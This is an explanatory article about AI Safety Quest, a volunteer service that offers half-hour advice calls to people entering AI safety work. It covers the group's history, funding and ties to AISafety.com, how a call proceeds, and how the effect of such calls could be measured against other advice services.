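# AI Safety Quest: volunteer advice calls for people entering AI safety work

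## What AI Safety Quest is and how it began

AI Safety Quest is a volunteer organisation that helps people who want to work on AI safety find a first step. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and it includes policy, advocacy and supporting roles as well as technical research. The group's main service is the navigation call, a free 30-minute video call between a newcomer and a volunteer called a navigator. Navigators learn about the field's courses, communities and projects, and suggest where each newcomer might begin. They are usually not experts in AI safety.

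AI Safety Quest is a response to a common complaint among newcomers to the field. Many people want to help, the group writes on its fundraising page, "but don't know where to start". They have plenty of resources to choose from. AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for the field, has a directory called *In-person AI safety communities* with more than ninety entries (many of them online, despite the title). There are also courses, fellowships, funders and job boards. In *Lots of links*, a reference page last updated in December 2024, Linsefors warns newcomers that "everything is a bit of a mess" because the field is young and growing fast.

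In early 2023 a clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who had recently joined the AI safety field, most of whom had first taken an interest six to eighteen months before. The aim was to find ideas for field-building, which is work that helps a field grow and function, such as training, advice and directories. Almost all the interviewees found AI safety hard to navigate, especially those from unusual backgrounds such as psychology or product management. Almost half had nobody around them who shared their interest. Interviewees often said they valued career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, but both services had room for only a fraction of their applicants.

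The interviewer avoided percentages because fourteen people were too few to show how common these problems were. Most interviewees came from a single Slack community that a complete beginner would be unlikely to find, so the sample probably missed the newest people. The invitation also said that the interviews would be about people's problems, which gave anyone without problems less reason to reply.

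Still, one of the interviewer's proposals is very close to what AI Safety Quest does. The interviewer suggested that people who knew more than a beginner, but were not top researchers, could advise beginners, and thought plenty of them might be ready to. No evidence links this proposal to the group's founding, which may well have come first. The interviews also showed a shortage of jobs, which a half-hour call can't change, although it can help someone choose between courses. Only two of the 14 people interviewed had a financially stable job in the field, though many had applied for numerous positions and fellowships, and the interviewer judged the surplus of junior people to be the more important bottleneck.

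Collecting everything on one website has only partly solved the first difficulty. User research by AISafety.com's team found that many regular users knew only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, according to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the post announcing the site's redesign. In January 2025, Bryce Robertson wrote in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* that many people who wanted to work on AI safety also didn't know which organisations and individuals offered advisory calls. Robertson manages AISafety.com and credits a call with 80,000 Hours for leading to that job.

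Besides the calls, AI Safety Quest offers Quest Parties, which are sessions that help people form or join a team to learn or work together, and Tavern Time, its drop-in online office hours. It also has a community on the chat platform Discord. Its activities have changed over the years. In 2024 the group said it hosted navigation calls, open discussions, and study cohorts that followed the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum from the course provider BlueDot Impact.

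### Alignment Ecosystem Development and plex

AI Safety Quest was incubated by Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit and volunteer community that builds and maintains online infrastructure for the AI safety field. In a forum comment, AED's founder, who goes by plex, described years of self-funded work that produced AISafety.com, the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, AED's own website and "lots of minor projects".

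A drawn map of the organisations in the field, which AED helped with at about the same time, gives some idea of how such help worked. A volunteer published the map in April 2023 and explained its origins in *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. plex had got the project started, and another organisation, Nonlinear, had paid for it through a bounty. The post also pointed readers to a directory of communities that AED volunteers had made, and to the monthly calls on which AED recruited more volunteers. plex also recruited at events. The notice for one of them, *Introduction to AI alignment ecosystem*, advertised a conversation about "joinable or foundable projects". People on the monthly calls can join an existing project or pitch a new one and look for helpers.

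Judging from AED's other projects, incubation there seems to have meant an initial push, a pool of volunteers and continuing advice, with little money involved. There is no record of what plex or AED did for AI Safety Quest in its first months.

On its 2024 fundraising page, Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) listed AI Safety Quest among the projects it partnered with and supported, not those it had built or maintained, and described it as "Incubated, fiscally supported, and advised by AED". Another version of the project list says only "incubated and advised by AED". That version was still online in June 2026, but its text is much older. It describes AISafety.com as still under reconstruction, as the 2024 fundraising page does, so the two wordings probably date from around the same time. The difference between them is therefore only weak evidence that AED later stopped its financial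 support.

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) evidently wrote a shorter list after the rebuild, with four "current key projects": AISafety.com, AISafety.info, an online course and a store of domain names for future projects. AI Safety Quest isn't on it, but AED may simply have trimmed the list to the projects it runs most directly. AISafety.info still describes AI Safety Quest as a project that AED supports.

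### When it started, and who started it

AI Safety Quest's founding date has to be inferred, but it was spring 2023 at the latest. In about May 2024, AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS, a mentorship programme for students and young scientists, asked people working in AI safety to volunteer as mentors for a joint scheme called Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS). In that request, they wrote that AI Safety Quest had operated for over a year.

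The forum profile of Chris Lonsberry, an IT consultant in Cleveland, Ohio, fits this date. Lonsberry reports "currently organizing" AI Safety Quest, just below a line about a local effective altruism group "launching in 2023". If Lonsberry wrote both lines at the same time, AI Safety Quest was running in 2023 or earlier. But Lonsberry may have written them at different times, so the MAGIS announcement is better evidence.

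Lonsberry was an organiser of AI Safety Quest. Whether Lonsberry also founded the group is undocumented, as are the names of any other founders. AED incubated the project, and plex founded AED, but that doesn't establish that plex also founded AI Safety Quest.

The mentorship scheme also reflected what the group had learned from its first year or so of navigation calls. Lonsberry welcomed the scheme, writing that mentorship was one of the services callers asked for most. The pilot was meant to give each participant six meetings with a mentor over three months in the second half of 2024.

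### Money

In November 2026, AI Safety Quest's page on the donation platform Every.org showed $5,100 raised, with the next milestone at $7,500. The $5,100 is a running total over an unstated period, not a yearly budget. The group's spending is undocumented.

AISafety.com receives about $100,000 a year, according to a preview build of its *About us* page that still has filler text in place of plex's biography. That is roughly twenty times the total AI Safety Quest had raised on its own page. All of AISafety.com's funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with the long-term survival of sentient life. The money covers one full-time and one part-time salary plus costs such as web hosting, and more than thirty volunteers do the rest of the work.

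Most of the website's funding is probably listed under AED's name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $91,000 in general support for AED, out of $34.33 million for the round, with the charity Ashgro receiving the money on AED's behalf. The published list has no separate entry for AISafety.com or AI Safety Quest. Whether AED passed any of its grant on to the navigators is undocumented.

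Grants of this size seem to be fairly new for AED. In its 2024 fundraiser, it said it had been mostly self-funded for most of its history and asked for donations so that some volunteers could go full-time. It had raised $13,965 on that page, more than AI Safety Quest had raised but far less than several people's salaries.

The donation page may also show what "fiscally supported" means. AI Safety Quest's appeal appears there under AISafety.com's logo and ends with a word-for-word copy of AISafety.com's mission statement about a "centralized, comprehensive, and up-to-date resource hub". Most likely, AI Safety Quest collects donations through AISafety.com's account because it has none of its own. If so, "fiscally supported" could mean that AISafety.com handles the group's money, whether or not it also gives the group any.

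### Ties to AISafety.com and AISafety.info

AISafety.com and AI Safety Quest are separate projects with a common supporter. Søren Elverlin, who founded a Danish AI safety group in 2016, bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017. The launch post for the resource site, *AISafety.com*, credits Elverlin as its owner and funder, and plex as one of the volunteers. Several of the site's lists, including those of communities and training programmes, began as AED projects. Robertson, who manages the site, now also leads AED, which has since moved AISafety.com from its partners to its key projects.

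AISafety.com lists AI Safety Quest in three of its directories, according to preview builds of the site from spring 2026. The *Advisors* page, updated on 16 March, has 22 entries, 19 of them active, and AI Safety Quest is second, after 80,000 Hours. Robertson had invited users to review advisers to help refine the ranking, so the order isn't arbitrary. But the site's team and the navigators share a backer, so the high position is not an independent endorsement. The communities directory has separate entries for AI Safety Quest's Discord server and AED's, and marks both as active. AI Safety Quest also appears in a directory of projects that need volunteers.

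AI Safety Quest's navigators in turn recommend AISafety.com. In a comment on the post about the site's redesign, someone writing on behalf of AI Safety Quest told the team that navigators shared the site more than any other resource. AISafety.com keeps its lists current, and navigators help callers choose from them.

AISafety.info, created by a volunteer team under the YouTuber Rob Miles, also refers people to the calls. In a preview build of the site's *Volunteer* page, the team recommends that would-be volunteers book calls with both AI Safety Quest and 80,000 Hours, and notes that 80,000 Hours doesn't accept everyone. The team also cites AI Safety Quest there as an example of important work held back by the field's shortage of funding. A shorter answer on the site, *How can I contribute to AI safety as a volunteer?*, suggests a call with either AED or AI Safety Quest as a way to find a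 project.

Most of these referrals come from within AED's circle. Linsefors's page also refers overwhelmed newcomers to AI Safety Quest for guidance, which is some evidence that the group has a reputation beyond that circle.

### The group in 2026

AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* page, updated on 24 March 2026, lists AI Safety Quest as active and looking for a webmaster, a social media manager and a volunteer recruiter. They would keep the website running and bring in callers and new volunteers, but wouldn't necessarily take calls themselves. Such work easily goes undone in an organisation without paid staff. Lonsberry's profile includes a request for advice on how to manage an organisation that depends on volunteers for its core mission.

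In a 2025 role description, AI Safety Quest said it hoped to recruit two navigators by the end of October that year, each for at least six months. That target suggests a small team, but the number of navigators at any one time is undocumented, as is whether the group filled the two places.

By about August 2026, AI Safety Quest was advertising more broadly for volunteers. The *Opportunities Board* of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, listed a remote, unpaid role called "Team Member, AI Safety Quest". Volunteers could work on advising, outreach, research, operations or community-building, with training and considerable freedom in how they did it.

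## How a navigation call works, from booking to next step

The fullest account of a navigation call is the role description AI Safety Quest used in 2025 when recruiting navigators, the people who give the calls. It asked them to offer each caller personal guidance, help the caller build a map of areas to focus on, suggest concrete next steps, and connect callers with people who have similar interests or complementary skills. Navigators have 30 minutes to do all of this. The description contains no script or timetable, so the order of a call and almost everything about the caller's side have to be inferred from the list of tasks.

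### Before the call

Callers most likely pick a time from an online calendar. AI Safety Quest wants navigators who are comfortable with scheduling tools, and Robertson told people who wanted to join AISafety.com's list of advisers to set up Calendly or a similar booking service. Whether callers also fill in a form about themselves is undocumented.

What callers should bring is also undocumented, but the length of the call is a good guide. Explaining a career for fifteen minutes uses half of it, so it makes sense to arrive with a few sentences about past work and study, a note of anything already read or applied for, and the most important question. It also helps to know how many hours are free each week, because someone with two can't take a next step that needs ten. AISafety.info advises would-be volunteers to make sure they have the time and motivation to finish what they take on, which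 is easier to judge before a call than during one.

Reading about AI safety before the call probably helps. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* describes a small pilot of similar calls by an adviser unconnected with the navigators. The adviser had expected callers who were already convinced that AI safety mattered and wanted help choosing programmes or meeting others, but many of the calls became introductions to the field. Only about 11 calls had taken place, and if the callers came from the post, they were probably newer to the subject than people who seek out a navigator. Still, an article or a video can explain what AI safety is, which leaves the half hour for questions about the caller's own situation.

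### The half hour itself

A navigator presumably begins by asking about the caller's background and aims, since personal guidance depends on both. Two software engineers with the same CV need different advice if one wants a paid research job and the other wants to help in their spare time. AI Safety Quest looks for navigators with strong active listening skills, so the caller may well do most of the talking at this point.

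The call then turns to the "map of focus areas", which AI Safety Quest mentions but doesn't describe. It could be a drawing, a shared document or just a conversation. It is probably meant to divide a large field into parts that the caller can compare, such as technical research, policy, advocacy and supporting work. For example, a lawyer who thinks the field only needs programmers might learn that it has legal work too. Katalina Hernandez, who is listed on AISafety.com's *Advisors* page, helps technical researchers with legal and policy questions such as compliance with the EU's AI Act.

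The map has to lead to something the caller can do. "Read the first week of a policy course by Sunday" is more useful than "learn about AI policy" because on Sunday the caller will know whether they did it. A small step is also easy to abandon, which matters because neither person can be sure after half an hour that the direction is right. A week's reading is a way to find out with much less commitment than a degree.

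Navigators should also "actively help" callers meet suitable people, but the role description doesn't explain how. Some might write to a contact on the caller's behalf, and others might only share a link to a group. New volunteers may not know many people to introduce callers to.

Navigators' work includes basic data tracking, so they probably record something about each call. What they record is undocumented, as is whether anyone later asks callers how they got on.

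### What the navigator signs up for

Navigators commit at least three hours a week for six months, at times that suit them. AI Safety Quest trains them in peer advising and in the field's organisations and resources. People who are unsure about applying can attend an information session first.

The group asks navigators to be available for "at least 1-4" calls a week, which leaves it unclear whether four is a maximum. If it is, calls take between half an hour and two hours of a navigator's three hours a week. Navigators presumably spend the remaining hour or more keeping up with the field, sending callers links and doing administration.

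A navigator who gives one to four calls a week would give about 26 to 104 calls in six months. The two navigators the group hoped to recruit in 2025 could therefore have added about 52 to 208 calls. These are estimates based on figures in an advertisement, not reported totals.

The true number would probably be towards the lower end, even if the group found both recruits. New navigators need time to train, people take holidays, some slots stay empty, and some callers don't turn up. In the LinkedIn pilot, about 11 of 27 booked calls had happened when the adviser wrote about it. The rest were no-shows, cancellations or calls still to come.

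### Why peers and not experts

AI Safety Quest looks for people who are confident they can learn about the field and find useful resources for others, instead of requiring expertise. It also counts experience of retraining or a difficult career change in an applicant's favour.

The main argument for having peers give the advice is that it leaves experienced researchers more time for research. Many beginners' questions, such as which introductory course to take or whether there is a local group, only require someone who knows what is available. A navigator who faced the same choices a year or two ago may remember which ones were confusing, while experts have often forgotten. Callers may also find it easier to admit ignorance to a peer.

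A caller usually knows less than the navigator and so can't easily tell good advice from bad. Lonsberry, an organiser of AI Safety Quest, asks in a forum profile for help becoming "a better coach and advisor" and improving their own view of the AI safety landscape. The group wants this attitude in its navigators, but the request also shows that even the organisers are still learning the field.

Advice goes out of date quickly, so a navigator who works from memory will sooner or later send someone to a service that has closed. A commenter on the 2023 post *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* mentioned that Nonlinear had begun to offer career coaching. By March 2026, AISafety.com's team had marked Nonlinear's advice service as inactive. Lonsberry once reported removing a link to an AI safety job board that BlueDot no longer maintained.

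Using a list that somebody else maintains reduces this risk. Under Robertson's published schedule for AISafety.com, the team checks for new events and programmes twice a week, for changed application deadlines every two weeks, and goes through most of the other lists every three months, which is more than a volunteer with three hours a week could do alone.

No list will help with a question that calls for judgement, such as whether a research idea is promising or a doctorate is worth four years. The navigator should admit to not knowing and refer the caller to someone else. AISafety.com's advisers include Effective Thesis for students planning their research and Pip Foweraker for grants and international logistics. There is no documentation of whether AI Safety Quest trains navigators to recognise such questions. This matters because a confident guess about a doctorate can do a caller far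 more harm than a dead link.

A navigator who knows the field's resources well may also be tempted to send a caller twenty links, which would leave the caller with the same problem as before the call. Two or three links, each with a reason, would probably help more.

### How navigators use AISafety.com

AISafety.com is the resource navigators share most. In a comment on its 2025 redesign, Lonsberry wrote that they could structure about a third of their calls as a guided walkthrough of the site. This was an offhand estimate of what they could do, so the share of calls that take this form may be different. But it fits the navigators' job, a large part of which is knowing what the field has to offer.

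The team redesigned the site to make it less overwhelming. According to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The new homepage directs visitors to the pages most relevant to them, and every page is easier to find from the menu at the top. In earlier research, the team had shown regular users pages they had never noticed, and the users often found them useful. A navigator giving a tour of the site can likewise show callers useful pages they haven't noticed.

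The site has kept growing. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, announced an eleventh page, for people who want to found organisations. Most questions that a caller might ask match one of the eleven:

| The caller's question | The page on AISafety.com |
|---|---|
| How can I learn the basics on my own? | Self-study courses |
| Who else is interested, near me or online? | Communities |
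| What can I attend or apply for soon? | Events and training programmes |
| Which organisations work on what? | Field map |
| How can I help without leaving my job? | Volunteer projects |
| Is anyone hiring? | Jobs, a selection from 80,000 Hours' database |
| Who might pay for my project? | Funders |
| How do I start an organisation? | Founder toolkit, with incubators, investors and organisations that can handle a new project's money |
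| How do I keep up with the news? | Newsletters, podcasts and other media |
| Where should I donate? | Donation guide |
| Who else could advise me? | Advisers |

The team has since split the events and training page in two. It also began to show how hard each option is to get into and what it costs or pays, as it explained in *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*. A navigator can use those details to rule out unsuitable programmes during the call.

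In some categories the site already picks out a resource for visitors. A 2026 preview build of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, highlights a BlueDot course as the standard introduction and the AI Alignment Slack as the largest community for live discussion. The team has also considered a chatbot that would choose resources to suit a visitor's goals, skills and location, which is a large part of a navigator's job.

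For now, some of the lists still need a person to interpret them. The *Volunteer projects* page of March 2026 has 34 entries, but only 17 are active. Another 14 are ideas without an owner, and three are paused. One of the active entries, a dataset of writing about AI alignment, needs a maintainer. A navigator can direct a newcomer to a project with a working team and leave the ownerless ideas for people with more experience.

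### Where callers can go next

After a call, people may be able to get more help at AI Safety Quest's Quest Parties and Tavern Time, although it is hard to tell which of these still run. A Quest Party would suit a caller who wants to study or build something but has nobody to do it with, and Tavern Time would suit one who thinks of another question a week later. The group's donation page, still online in November 2026, describes both in the present tense, but the text is undated and gives no times for either. The group kept a calendar on the events service Luma in 2025, so a caller could look there for upcoming sessions.

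The evidence is better for the Discord server, which AISafety.com still listed as active in spring 2026. It may be the easiest of these options to try for a caller who has nobody nearby to talk to.

The study cohorts, which followed BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, are recorded only for 2024. AISafety.info's *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* describes the standard version of that course as three and a half hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion a week for eight weeks. The total is 40 hours, much longer than the call that might lead to it. There is no record of whether AI Safety Quest's cohorts kept to the same timetable.

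A caller can still form a similar group without the organisation's help. Ang (2026), in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, explains that the materials for one of BlueDot's newer courses are free online, and that the application is for access to a community of more than 8,000. A few callers who met on Discord could work through them together, but they would have to find their own facilitator.

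Callers who would rather volunteer than study can join AED's monthly Volunteer Opportunities Call, which introduces people to projects that need help. One version of AISafety.com's *Advisors* page lists it as active in March 2026, but another version with the same date leaves it out. The team may have decided that a group call didn't belong in a list of advisers, so the omission is weak evidence that the calls had stopped. People who can't attend can reach AED through Discord or email, according to its listing on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*.

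Volunteering of this kind can be ordinary work. AISafety.info's page for prospective volunteers features Mateusz Bagiński, who had some software engineering skills and joined its team in September 2022. Over the next year, Bagiński spent several hours a week, when time allowed, improving the site's chatbot and moving its articles into Google Docs. There is no sign that Bagiński had a navigation call, but a software engineer who booked one might well leave with a similar task.

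### The 2024 mentoring pilot

A half-hour call can help someone choose a direction, but it can't help with difficulties that come up later. In 2024, AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS set up the MAGIS pilot to offer longer support. They had seen interest in AI safety surge over the previous year. Months-long training programmes had multiplied in response, but mentorship hadn't kept pace. Lonsberry hoped the pilot would help people move from wanting to do something to "working on a meaningful AIS [AI safety] project".

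The organisers recruited mentors before mentees. They looked for volunteers who did AI safety research or worked in a related area such as outreach or technical governance. Mentee applications were to open in mid-June. The organisers planned to match mentors with mentees in July, based on the background each mentor reported and the help each mentee requested, such as technical experience, career advice or help with soft skills.

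Each of the six meetings would last an hour by default, and the three months would begin in late July, though pairs could agree on a different schedule. The organisers also promised regular check-ins, a shared Discord space and at least two webinars for all mentees.

Mentoring one person for six hours takes as much time as twelve navigation calls. It also takes the time of someone who already works in the field, which the calls save by using peers as navigators. Mentoring on this model could therefore never reach as many people as the calls, and would have to help each person much more to be worth the time.

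It is unknown whether the mentoring helped. The organisers' main evidence in advance was that participants in Sci.STEPS's first season had found mentoring very helpful. But Sci.STEPS served students and young scientists in general, and people trying to enter AI safety face a much smaller job market. The organisers planned to survey participants in late October 2024, but the public record contains no survey results and no figures for how many pairs started or finished.

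### An invented caller

Ines is a caller invented for illustration. She tests payroll software in Porto, has about four free hours a week, and has watched some videos about the dangers of AI. A colleague sends her AISafety.com's list of advisers. She applies to 80,000 Hours and, while she waits for an answer, books a navigation call for the following Tuesday. Before the call, she writes down her question, which is whether she should take a master's degree in machine learning.

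The navigator, a former teacher, asks Ines about her work and what she would like to be doing in a year. As she answers, Ines realises that she likes her job and doesn't want to leave it. She had considered the degree only because it seemed to be the way into AI safety work. They discuss technical research, policy and supporting work, and she quickly loses interest in policy. The navigator admits being unable to judge whether the degree would lead to a research job and suggests she save that question for 80,000 Hours.

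Supporting work looks more promising because AISafety.com wants volunteers for user research and testing, and Ines spends her days testing. The navigator sends her links to the list of volunteer projects and the reading for an introductory course, and invites her to the Discord server in case she wants to do the reading with others.

That evening Ines emails the project's contact and offers two hours a week. By the end of the month she has tested the events page on an old phone and reported four faults, though she still hasn't decided about the master's.

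## How to judge whether the calls help

Ines found useful work after her call, but she already had a link to AISafety.com and might have found the same project without talking to anyone. A call's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the caller did after it and what they would have done without it. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect for AI Safety Quest's calls.

There are also no public figures for how many calls the group has given, how satisfied callers were or what they did later. On its fundraising page, AI Safety Quest describes its services but gives no results. The closest thing to feedback there is a few comments from donors, one of whom calls the work "quite neglected". When AI risk was in the news, AISafety.info's team named AI Safety Quest among several advice services that were "getting overwhelmed", which is evidence of demand for advice but doesn't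 show whether the advice helped.

The lack of published figures isn't evidence that the calls fail. Following up with callers takes hours that volunteers could spend on more calls, and the navigators may have records they haven't published.

### What to measure

Satisfaction is easy to measure, but a caller can enjoy a half-hour call and then do nothing. A more useful record would start with the caller's aim at booking, so that someone who wants to help at weekends isn't counted as a failure for not getting a job in the field.

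The navigator would then write down the agreed step, specifically enough to check, and ask some months later whether the caller took it. Plans often fall through. In a 2025 review of its work, High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, removed a few career transitions that it had counted earlier but that never happened.

It is much harder to record the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the call. 80,000 Hours has been working on this problem for over a decade. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 107 significant plan changes by December 2013, each a shift of at least 20% in someone's plans that was "plausibly attributable" to the organisation. 80,000 Hours later sorted changes into groups worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely the change was without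 its help and how much the person's expected impact rose or fell. Scores could be negative to account for bad advice.

As a much simpler test, volunteers could ask callers at booking what they expect to do over the next few months without a call, then compare the answers with what the callers actually do. That would give callers less room to exaggerate the navigator's influence out of politeness.

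In an invented example, navigators speak to 100 people, and each caller agrees on a next step. Six months later, 60 of them answer a survey, and 30 of those have taken the step. A 50% success rate would overstate the effect of the calls, because 15 of the 30 would have taken the step anyway. If the people who answered are typical, the calls made the difference for 15 out of 60, or 25%. If the calls didn't help any of the 40 who didn't answer, the figure is 15 out of 100, or 15%.

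More replies would narrow that range. If 90 people had answered and a quarter of them had benefited, the lower figure would be 22.5%. But even if everyone replied, the survey wouldn't show whether callers were right about what they would have done without the call. If 20 of the 30 would really have taken the step anyway, the 25% drops to about 17%. The calculation also leaves out anyone whom a navigator talked out of a good plan.

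A randomised waiting list would replace these guesses with a comparison. AI Safety Quest would randomly choose half its applicants to get a call straight away and ask the other half to wait six months. It would survey everyone just before the second group's calls began. If 40% of the first group had started a course or a project, against 25% of the second, the best estimate of the calls' effect would be 15 percentage points, net of any harm they did. Both groups would have to answer the same questions, so the survey couldn't rely on whether people had taken a step agreed on in a call, because the second group wouldn't have had one yet.

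Making people wait for a call is hard to justify unless navigators have more applicants than they can see. With only 50 people in each group, a gap of 15 points could easily be luck. A hundred in each would be safer, but 100 calls is about as many as one busy navigator would give in six months. People who have waited half a year for a call may also not answer the survey.

### The nearest evidence

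Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people on careers in animal advocacy, ran a similar trial and had the same trouble with its surveys. Its paper *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes how the charity randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants and invited them to a call of about an hour. It gave 62 calls and told the applicants it hadn't chosen that it couldn't help them. Six months after people applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of progress.

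The charity took the results as tentative evidence that the calls helped. It found no effect on attitudes, and the difference in career plans wasn't statistically significant. More people dropped out of the group without calls, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

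Animal Advocacy Careers also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoided the problem of missing survey answers. Those results looked promising too, but the ratings were subjective and most people hadn't had time to change jobs.

This is the best available evidence that a single advice call can change what people do, but it is weak. The calls were twice as long as a navigator's, and most callers already knew the effective altruism community. But the charity suspected that its calls most helped people who were keen and already taking steps but didn't yet know the movement's ideas well. Some of AI Safety Quest's callers are probably similar.

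The charity tested a nine-week online course in the same way. It guessed the course was slightly better value, because an extra student cost almost nothing while an extra call took about two hours of staff time. It also thought courses and calls could work well together, which is encouraging for navigators, who often have a course to recommend.

80,000 Hours has given far more calls, but its published figures lack a control group. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that people rated the usefulness of its 2024 calls 6.03 out of 7 on average, and that this average had been at least 5.88 every year since 2020. On its page *Personalised career advice*, it reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend it to a friend and 76% said they had changed their plans to something with more impact. Like the 30 people who took a step in the invented survey, the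 76% may include many who would have changed their plans anyway.

These ratings are a poor guide to volunteer calls, because 80,000 Hours chooses the people it expects to help most and its advisers are paid specialists. Its 2026 job advert, *Open position*, offered £105,000 to £125,000 in London for an adviser who would hold 10 to 12 calls a week. Candidates had to know at least one area well enough for a specialist to take them seriously. A volunteer navigator can also help people reflect on their career and choose something to try, but usually can't match that knowledge.

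The LinkedIn pilot of 2026 is closer to what navigators do. The adviser was a former Google employee who organised a local effective altruism group, and the post was for people who had been laid off. All 27 bookings came within a day. From the first 11 or so calls, the adviser chose five people to stay in touch with, two of them for monthly coaching. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot's courses because of the project, and one mid-career professional had got a place on a security residency.

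Nobody knows how many of them would have done so anyway, and some may have applied after reading the post without having a call. The more useful finding for navigators is that newcomers couldn't make much sense of a guide to the field or a job board without help, which the adviser realised when opening both during the calls. This supports the navigators' practice of going through AISafety.com with a caller, though it comes from one person's impressions of a few conversations.

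### The choices in 2026

A newcomer who wants advice can choose between people and software:

| Service | Access | Expertise | Personal contact | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Quest | No known selection of callers | Trained volunteers, usually not experts | Half-hour call and a Discord community | Recruiting volunteers in about August 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | Selects applicants for calls; its chatbot is open to anyone with an account | Paid specialists | Call, with possible introductions to experts and employers | Hiring in August 2026 |
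| Other advisers on AISafety.com | Often limited to a profession, country or type of problem | Varies widely | Usually a call, sometimes a longer programme | 17 active in March 2026 |
| AI Safety Careers Navigator | Anyone willing to upload a CV | Automated | None | Launch announcement only |

80,000 Hours is the obvious first choice for people it accepts. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and gave 1,317 calls, or about one call for every seven applications. In 2020 the ratio was about one to three. Some people have more than one call, so these aren't exact acceptance rates, but competition has increased. 80,000 Hours has since raised its standard for accepting applicants again, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. At the end of 2025 it had four advisers, who planned roughly 300 calls for the next quarter, according to its *Half-year update*.

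In a reply to *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of 80,000 Hours' advising team wrote that it would set a higher bar for applicants who weren't mainly interested in working on AI. 80,000 Hours also prefers people who already know its ideas, so complete beginners have a weaker chance. The application form takes about ten minutes, and the organisation usually replies within two weeks. It makes sense to apply and book a navigation call while waiting, especially as a rejection may not reflect much on the applicant. An automated system helps review applications and makes some decisions without a person checking them.

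Most of the other advisers on AISafety.com's list serve particular groups. According to *Advisors*, Successif helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk, Impactful Government Careers advises people who want to work in the UK government, and Magnify Mentoring pairs people from underrepresented groups with mentors. Elverlin, who owns the site's domain, offers calls to people with unusual backgrounds. Arkose used to advise experienced machine-learning researchers, but its advice service is now inactive. Only a few, such as Probably Good and Collective Action for Existential Safety, are as general as AI Safety Quest.

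The AI Safety Careers Navigator is an automated tool with no apparent connection to AI Safety Quest's navigators. Users upload a CV and answer a few questions, and the tool suggests next steps, explains them and answers follow-up questions. Its maker, who was on a field-building fellowship and had never written code before, built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and asked users to report bad advice. There is no documentation of whether the tool still works or how good its suggestions are.

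80,000 Hours now recommends its own chatbot as the first step for new visitors. Such software is available at any hour and can suggest a course as quickly as a navigator. Navigators probably add the most when a caller doesn't know what to ask, needs encouragement or wants to meet someone.

### Scarce mentors and openings

Even good advice may be of little use if newcomers mainly lack mentors and jobs. AI Safety Quest's callers asked for mentors so often that the group helped set up the MAGIS pilot. Jobs are competitive too. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned that its job board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024. If a navigator helps someone win a fellowship place that would have gone to another applicant, the field gains only the difference between the two, which could be very small.

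Mentorship programmes report much better results than any advice service. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Constellation pays its fellows and pairs them with senior mentors for months, but it also selects them, so many might have found such work anyway. A navigator can at least tell suitable callers about the fellowship.

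Some employers also struggle to find the right people. De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reported in August 2026 that the organisation's headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. They had a database of more than 16,000 candidates, yet about half the people who got such jobs had never been in it. *Building the field of AI safety* argues that field-building is short of people because most of those with the right skills prefer research or policy. An experienced event organiser might never have considered field-building.

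So the objection is strongest for beginners who want a paid research job. A call could do much more for an experienced project manager who doesn't know the field needs project managers, or for someone like Ines who is happy to volunteer.

### Breadth without depth

Lens Academy, a nonprofit that teaches people about the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), argues that most introductions to AI safety cover too many topics in too little depth. It says people finish them unable to explain why alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend, is "genuinely hard", and then struggle to judge which work is worth doing.

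Lens offers a free course that anyone can join. An AI tutor asks students to explain ideas in their own words and helps them improve their answers. Lens tried it on 20 students over seven weeks, then prepared a larger test for April 2026. The course is still running, or at least still being developed. Its founder, Luc Brinkman, wrote in September that the founding team was in place and volunteers were welcome. Confusingly, Lens calls the people who lead its discussion groups "navigators".

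Lonsberry seems to be involved in both AI Safety Quest and Lens. Lens names a "Chris Lons" as a part-time contributor to its course content and strategy. The LessWrong user page that lists Lens's launch post also lists a comment about mentorship that appears on Lonsberry's Effective Altruism Forum profile. Lonsberry is therefore very probably Chris Lons and may well have co-written the post. So an organiser of broad advice apparently sees a need for deeper teaching as well, though that doesn't make the argument AI Safety Quest's official view.

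Lens gives no data on how many newcomers lack this understanding. In the LinkedIn pilot, some callers with experience in content moderation assumed that AI safety was mostly about harmful content, which slightly supports Lens's claim. A half-hour call can't teach anyone much about alignment, but a navigator can recommend a course that does, such as Lens's.

How well a caller needs to understand alignment also depends on the work. Someone can test web pages for AISafety.com well without a theory of alignment, but choosing a research topic without one could waste years. To check whether callers who plan to do research are learning enough, navigators could ask them a few months after the call to briefly explain the problem they hope to solve.
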